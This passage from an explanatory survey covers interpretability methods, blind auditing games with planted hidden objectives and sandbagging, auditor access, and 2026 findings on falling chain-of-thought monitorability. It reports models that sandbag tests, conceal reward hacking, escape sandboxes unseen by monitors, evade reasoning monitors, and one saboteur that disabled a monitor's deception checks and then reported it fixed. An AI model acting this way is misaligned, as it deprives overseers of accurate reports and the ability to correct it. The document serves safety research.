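Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The monitorability tax that OpenAI described for models with longer written reasoning looks small by comparison. Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model prevent this. On Nvidia's H100, the parts designed for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues see room for better software, but they do not expect this kind of sparse model to catch up and consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way.

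"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small "bridges" that translated the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's activation for quote type (single or double) and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A sparse model trained only on a narrow subject, such as deception, might be affordable and still help an auditor. But the auditor would have to show that the bridges had not missed something the dense model was doing.

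Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this limit and the high cost of training as open problems. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights, so these models are larger overall but not far beyond the limit.

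Studying one task at a time does not show how much of the whole model people can understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and used a language model to write a short program describing those places. They then tested the description on new text.

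In an invented example, removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and according to its description, the weight matters only for numbers starting with 20. Restoring the weight just for those numbers lowers the loss by 0.009, which undoes 90% of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else undoes 10%. The description passes because the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, since one that covered everything would be useless.

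Under the strictest version of the test, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had a description that passed. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same design, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparsity therefore made individual weights much easier to describe, but even in the best model, most nonzero weights still lacked a reliable short description. A description that passes also describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

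Another option is to limit how many units can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Of the 8,192 units they studied in each layer, only the eight with the highest activations could pass anything on. To test readability, a language model described what activated a unit, then used the description to predict whether new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

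The sparse model needed eight times as many of these units as the dense model to reach the same loss. That is a much smaller overhead than sparse weights require, although the model still has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the top eight. Korznikov and colleagues hope to reduce the computation with designs that run only part of a network for each token. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on material harder than children's stories.

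### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has built named concepts into a much larger language model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace every token it writes to the text it was given, concepts people can understand, and its training data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. If this works reliably, a developer could suppress an unwanted concept directly instead of collecting thousands of examples of better behaviour.

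Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's technical report, puts its average benchmark score within about 10% of those of open models of similar size. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training, so readability may not account for the whole gap. Measuring how much readability reduces performance would require an opaque model trained with the same data and computing power. Guide Labs also claims that ability and readability improve together as models grow, based on training runs across a thousandfold range of computing power. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they are harder to dismiss than results from a toy model.

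Named concepts may carry information beyond what their names suggest, as the concept scores for birds and X-rays did. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match concept labels could make the model look readable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. Strengthening or suppressing a concept can show that it affects the output, but not that it carries only the information its name suggests.

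Steerling-8B also learned thousands of concepts that nobody had named in advance. The examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text encoding. These concepts are easy to find, which could be an advantage over searching an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder. But someone still has to work out what each one means, and an auditor looking for hidden aims might care most about the concepts that are hardest to label.

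### Turning a network into a program

Some researchers train an ordinary network, let it discover a method, and then replace it with a program that people can read. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers as they go. The procedure has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
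2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
3. Find clusters in its hidden states and match them to bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that connect these values, and write them as Python code.

In the second step, Michaud and colleagues look for a tidy version of the network's hidden activations among the many that would produce the same outputs. For a network that added the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step used constants such as 198 and 483 in a tangle of additions and subtractions. With this step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

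In another task, a network added two binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The extracted program adds the numbers much as a person would on paper. To add 3 and 1, or 011 and 001 in binary, it starts on the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. In the middle, 1 + 0 plus the carried 1 gives 0 and carries 1. On the left, 0 + 0 plus the carried 1 gives 1. The result is 100, which is 4.

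The researchers then used a program verifier to prove that this code correctly adds any two binary numbers, however long, which no amount of testing could have established. They did this step by hand but would like to automate it.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting a task as solved only if the program made no mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess the rule from examples, solved 30, but it failed 13 of the tasks that the method solved. The tasks were small, with lists of 10 or 20 items and rules such as finding a running total. Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate of about half applies only to tasks a network had already mastered. Some extractions failed because the hidden states were noisy, and others because the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct values. Language models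 also represent a great deal as continuous quantities, and most of what they do has no exact rule to recover.

### Scientist AI

Other researchers want developers to build a different kind of system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would form theories about what produced the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

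A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If it predicts that a bank will fail and customers believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accurate predictions could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. They also consider restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the answer.

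One objection is that companies want systems that act. An agent that can write code, run it and fix the mistakes is more useful than a system that only answers questions, so a developer who refuses to build agents might lose customers to one who builds them. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

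Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could supervise agents as well as replace them. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. MONA also relies on an overseer's judgement of each step, but applies it during training. Bengio and colleagues add that a Scientist AI could help with research on safer systems, which they consider especially dangerous to do with agents.

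This reply reduces the commercial cost, but the agent's safety then depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the Scientist AI is itself a large neural network, its estimates are open to the same doubt as the reporter's answers in the diamond vault, because removing a system's goals does not make it readable. The 2025 proposal sets out a research plan and does not test a complete Scientist AI, so the design's loss in performance is still unknown.

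### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that a system meets a safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system will satisfy the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

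Suppose a neural network controls a warehouse robot. In the world model, the robot moves at no more than 1 metre a second, can always stop within half a second, and works near people who move at no more than 3 metres a second. The specification is that the robot must never hit anyone while it is moving. In half a second, the robot can travel at most 0.5 metres and a person 1.5 metres, so a safe rule is to brake whenever someone comes within 2 metres. A simple controller can enforce this rule whatever the neural network outputs. A verifier can then prove that the combination is safe without anyone understanding the network.

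The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If someone rides through the warehouse on a scooter at 5 metres a second, the robot would need 3 metres to be safe, and the proof does not rule out a collision. The argument for testing the parts of a driving system separately also depended on its assumptions. The specification is hard to write too. Engineers can define a collision fairly precisely, but it is much harder to list every effect that a general-purpose assistant should avoid when advising millions of people.

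Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover only the future effects that matter for the specification. Where possible, it should overestimate what could go wrong. In the warehouse, developers could assume that people move at up to 6 metres a second, which would cover the scooter. They can also use several world models when they are unsure which is right.

This reply is reasonable for a robot or another system with a limited job, but caution reduces performance. At 6 metres a second, the robot would have to brake whenever someone came within 3.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move. For a general-purpose assistant, a world model cautious enough to cover every way people might use its answers could rule out nearly every answer. The proof about binary addition shows that a method learned by a neural network can be verified, but it needed no model of people or their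 surroundings, and its specification was just the definition of addition.

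## Blind audits of models with a planted flaw

Most AI systems in use have neither a readable design nor a proof of safety, so auditors have to look for flaws after training. Normally nobody knows how many flaws they miss. A blind audit, or auditing game, tests them on a flaw that was planted deliberately. A red team trains a model to have a hidden objective or unwanted behaviour, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did. The organisers know what was planted, so they can check whether the blue team found it despite the model's opacity.

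### The first game and its automated replay

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and they had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Amodei noted that interpretability tools helped some of those teams. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit blind.

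AI agents can play the same game as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 replay with an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

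According to Anthropic, interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning, so neither one alone explains the result. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, which may succeed less often on other models.

### Looking for models that hold back

Every team in the original game investigated a flawed model, so an auditor who suspected every model would have been right. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) included models with no planted flaw in its own game, which tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. Developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing it for dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbags could be deployed with too few safeguards.

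In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team of three or four people received five models and their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, it also received a weaker model that it knew to be benign. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each benign one.

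| Model | What it really did | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team got only Oak right, and partly for the wrong reason. It was 75% confident that Oak was deliberately underperforming on the hacking test, which was correct, but 92% confident that Oak was doing the same on the reasoning test, which was not. It also raised false alarms about all three benign models and declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but it missed Oak because it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test.

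The blue team raised false alarms because some innocent models looked suspicious. The red team had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument. On tic-tac-toe, the small comparison model won or drew 97% of its games, so larger models that played worse seemed to be underperforming on purpose. The blue team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. It behaved just like that model, which the team had been told to trust, and presumably aroused suspicion because it appeared to be much larger.

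Reading transcripts and changing the prompts worked poorly. Deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tests, and the blue team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them more. The team had some reason to distrust the probes, because the double negatives also triggered them.

The most effective method was to train a model on the test itself. A single correct demonstration restored both sandbagging models to their full performance. Training on other tests and training the models to stop refusing requests both failed. Training on the test sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this method to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected any. It requires at least one correct demonstration, which may be hard to get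 for a task no person has managed.

After the game, the two teams tried more methods together. Sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and adding noise to the activations all showed some promise, but both teams already knew the answers by then.

The game had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate detection rates reliably. It may also have been unusually hard. The red team trained the models to sandbag directly, so their written reasoning didn't reveal it. A model that had to plan its sandbagging in words might reveal it there. On the other hand, a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist the training that worked so well against sandbagging here.

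### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a light version of its pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had trained three of the variants to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results.

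He sorted all five correctly. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur, and each benign model a probability below 50%. In one incriminating conversation, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the monitor so that it no longer looked for deception or self-preservation, then reported that the problem was fixed.

The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three. It had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on single conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

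This task was much easier than AISI's because anyone who read the right transcript could see the sabotage. The difficulty was finding that transcript, and more labour or better software can help with that. In AISI's game, people could read the relevant transcripts and still not know whether the model was unable to do a task or only pretending to be. That problem is closer to what opacity means, and it required people to look beyond the model's outputs.

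### Comparing the tools

*AuditBench* allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or praised the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They report that without this last step, the models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time and those trained on conversations about 9%. The stronger method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

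The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end of a run. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
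| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. They worked well only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often left them unused. It never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

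White-box tools gave mixed results. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made little difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Models trained on conversations with the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

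One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. That rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed the agent features related to regulation, and to 14 with an activation oracle. But it rose to 15 with each of two prompting tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them.

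The agent did not always reach the right answer when its tools gave it good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Adjusting activations for honesty led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It may narrow with better agents, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available.

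These results count against the idea that reading activations will reliably beat asking good questions. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary chat window is enough for an audit. Auditors need control over the model's raw input to prompt it outside the chat format or make it write the user's side, and a company can easily withhold that control while still letting them ask any question.

### The argument over access

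Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so queries can reveal failures but can't prove there are none without further assumptions. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that cause a failure, alter the model's activations directly, or train it further to see whether a supposedly removed ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code and the developer's internal test results.

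They give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Queries can only turn up examples of the model doing this or not doing it. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, auditors would have stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. But the test will seldom give this result, because a model that understands what a user has written will usually represent their politics somewhere. Finding that representation does not show that the model panders to them.

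At present, the strongest grounds for deeper access are that it lets auditors retrain a model and find out how its developer trained it. Further training, which requires more than query access, was the best method in AISI's auditing game, and searching the training data was key in Anthropic's. Interpretability tools also helped in Anthropic's game, but they added little on many of the *AuditBench* models. Information about how customers use a model helps too. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its score for how well its conversations passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the audited models' rate of cheating did not change significantly.

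*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to output access, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system will behave in practice and collecting them avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It calls output access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest.

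The case for giving auditors more access is stronger when models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies cannot run this experiment. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unwritten signs of suspicion in 6.5% of cases and written ones in 0.8%.

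Apollo Research asks developers to give outside auditors, at a minimum, the full chain of thought, the activations, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside auditors should be able to do so too. Apollo makes its money from such evaluations and would benefit from these rules, but the o3 experiment still supports its point about editing the reasoning.

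Developers have resisted giving auditors deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest developers also worry that their models and trade secrets will leak, and that audits will expose weak performance or careless management, leading to bad publicity or lawsuits.

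To reduce the risk of leaks, a developer could let auditors run their tools on its servers without copying the weights, or have them work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality rules for financial auditors could serve as a legal model. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Still, building a system that is both flexible and secure remains a research problem, and Apollo leaves the details to be worked out. No safeguard can remove the worry about embarrassment and liability, because audits are meant to expose faults. Casper and colleagues conclude that without legal requirements, developers will still have strong incentives to limit access.

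### When the search finds nothing

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually add it through brief training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes only a small, interpretable part of what the model represents. A flaw that developed gradually over all of training could be more diffuse. Training method alone produced large differences between the *AuditBench* models, which suggests caution about applying any success rate to a model whose flaw has some other origin. A natural flaw could also be easier to find than a planted one, since most accidental flaws have no red team working to conceal them.

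Repeating a failed audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose auditors find planted flaws 35% of the time. If every flaw had the same 35% chance of being found in each independent audit, ten audits would all miss it only about 1.3% of the time. But if half of the flaws had a 70% chance of being found and the other half had none, the average would still be 35%, and auditors would miss about half of the flaws whether they ran ten audits or a thousand.

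*AuditBench* looks more like the second case. With chat alone, the agent noticed an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it recognised a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17, and it almost never found some of the behaviours that depended on context. Auditors can improve their chances by using tools that fail in different ways. Petri's reports, for example, raised the figure for deferring to users from 17 to 41, but lowered the one for animal welfare from 60 to 37. When a flaw has not been planted, auditors have no list of right answers to show them which tool is correct.

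## Measurements and incidents in frontier models

Researchers can measure how much of its reasoning a frontier model writes down, how well it controls that text and how often monitors catch it misbehaving in tests, even without a list of planted flaws to check against. Many of these results got worse in 2026.

### What experts expected in May

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). They concluded that oversight depends on properties of current models that are likely to erode. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three of these properties: models reason in text, they have a limited ability to game evaluations, and people can interpret some of their internal representations. Existing techniques largely worked for the time being.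 Taylor wrote in a personal note on the report that people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad, for instance by reading its chain of thought or because the model admitted it.

The report describes more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Besides reasoning without text, future models might store their memories in a form nobody can read, or keep changing their weights while in use. The Institute rated how severe each problem would be and how likely it was to become that severe before AI systems fully automate AI research. It defined "likely" as a chance of 55% to 75%. If five of the problems each had a 60% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one becoming that severe would be about 99%. They are probably not independent, because more capable models would bring on several at once, and several kinds of oversight could then fail together.

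The experts disagreed about how much this would matter. They differed on whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning, and on whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring and blocking actions alone. If developers can do this, losing the chain of thought would be tolerable. Interviews cannot settle these questions, and a list of twenty possible problems is hard to prove wrong because some of them will probably occur. The Institute also recommended measuring the properties that oversight depends on, which is a better test of its forecast.

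### What the Institute had measured by December

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that the Institute, in testing frontier models before release, found many of the properties weakening, some faster than it had anticipated.

The largest change was in how much a model can work out without writing. The researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and estimated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

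*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release in September, describes an earlier estimate by the Institute of about 30 minutes, made in limited testing time. The Institute warned that this figure might be too high because of contamination, meaning that some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data. Contamination would make the model look better at unwritten reasoning than it is, because it could recall an answer without working it out. But even if the true figure were only 20 minutes, half the later estimate of 40, it would still be more than three times the previous best.

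Competition mathematics is also an unusual task, because the question contains everything needed to solve the problem. An agent trying to do serious damage usually has to gather information and react to it along the way, which may take more written reasoning. The result still shows that the written part of a model's reasoning can shrink quickly from one generation to the next.

The Institute also instructed models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

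Monitoring actions, which the May report had called a floor for oversight, also turned out to be weaker. The researchers tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, which the Institute identified only by the code name DERWENT.

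The 45% excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. In 100 runs, it would therefore refuse 64 times and escape undetected in about 16 of the other 36. In the formula for undetected harm, refusals reduce the number of attempts, while the 45% combines the chance of completing an escape with the chance of not being caught. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so users would not have had access to it in this form. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

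Models also showed more awareness of being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 wrote about whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such suspicion would be harder to detect if a model didn't write it down, and Anthropic had already found activations that suggested unwritten suspicion in an earlier Mythos model.

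### What developers said about their own models

OpenAI was the most explicit about the decline. It publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the chain of thought. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning also did significantly worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating.

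OpenAI was not more alarmed because it found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it expects the risk to be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written notes can help with a harmful task without revealing what they are for, just as a conspirator's notebook might contain only a train timetable. This objection is fair, because although OpenAI's finding implies a limit on how much a model can conceal, the model may still be able to conceal what it is doing on problems harder than those it can solve without writing anything.

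OpenAI's other reason was that Astra seems to behave better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of that the monitor detects. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor detects 80 of them. If Astra receives 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times under an equally effective monitor, or 80 times under one that now detects only half. In the second case, a 50% drop in flags would reflect a 20% drop in misbehaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra stays within security boundaries, so the improvement may well be real, but comparing the two models by their flags requires knowing how much the monitor's performance changed.

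Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported milder versions of the same problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google as calling the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models". Google also described Argon's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation, so a model can become harder to monitor even when its reasoning stays readable. Anthropic raised concerns mainly about its most powerful models, the Mythos models. Its audits consistently found some written reasoning that did not match what the model was doing, although its more powerful models were improving on this measure.

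It is less clear whether OpenAI changed Astra's design. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model partly with a technique that makes it more capable but hides some of its reasoning. Other reports said the design was a looped transformer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused but did not deny that the model had more depth.

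*Astra is hard to monitor* treats the loops as real but small, and says OpenAI believes they have done little damage so far. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of the company's models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Together, these statements suggest a modest increase in depth. It would be surprising if that alone took a model from 6-minute problems to 40-minute ones.

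### Control over written reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI published tests of whether models could follow simple instructions about how to write their chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Researchers combined these instructions with existing test questions to make more than 13,000 tasks and tried them on 13 models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports success rates from 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models. Often a model wrote in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. The results looked reassuring because a model that could shape its chain of thought at will might be able to keep things from a monitor.

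Larger models had somewhat more control, but models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. The success rate of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. OpenAI said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and promised to report the measurement for future models.

Six months later, the company kept that promise, and the result was very different. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and Astra reached 60.9%. The March figures were not limited to this range of lengths, so they are not directly comparable with these three. Financial Express reports that Astra also wrote substantially less in some tests when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

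Other developers saw no such jump. Davies and Bearman report that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Claude Mythos Preview. Google judged that Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. The difference between the three companies' results suggests that greater capability does not inevitably bring such a jump, although their tests may differ too much to compare.

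A model's control over its text, such as writing in lowercase on request, also doesn't show that it can plan something harmful without mentioning it, or that it would. In November, OpenAI published a study of the models from GPT-5 to Astra, and the Russian business magazine Инк summarised it. In some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors. The researchers therefore treat control as an indirect sign of risk.

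Later that autumn, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as finding it better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He adds that monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had measured low control in March, partly to get early warning of this kind of evasion, which had begun to appear in tests by November.

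### Why reasoning became harder to monitor

When Astra came out, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out changes in architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. According to Инк, the November study links the decline to greater capability, but also to architectural choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power.

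The broader explanation seems more plausible. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that the drop was larger than expected from capability alone, based on earlier trends. It also suggests that pretraining data may have contributed, because the internet now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these causes to assess because OpenAI's own findings seem to conflict. Its December 2025 study found that average monitorability rose early in two large training runs and then changed little. On some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, however, the chain of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced control, whereas Astra's control increased as its training went on.

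These results may all be right if the effect of training depends on what the model can already do without writing out its working. Suppose training gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 0.01 for every 100 tokens. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of working and is right 98% of the time earns an average reward of 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. If the same model is right only 30% of the time with 200 tokens, it earns 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so training teaches it to write the working out. If a more capable model is right 90% of the time with 200 tokens, it earns 0.88, and the same training teaches it to leave the working out. Reinforcement learning would then look harmless until models passed a certain level of ability. In this example, capability, training and the token penalty were all necessary for the change, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused it.

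Training can also put direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. OpenAI tries to avoid this, but found that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It saw no clear loss of monitorability as a result, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability. GPT-5.5 was not affected, so accidental grading does not explain why control rose so steeply after that model.

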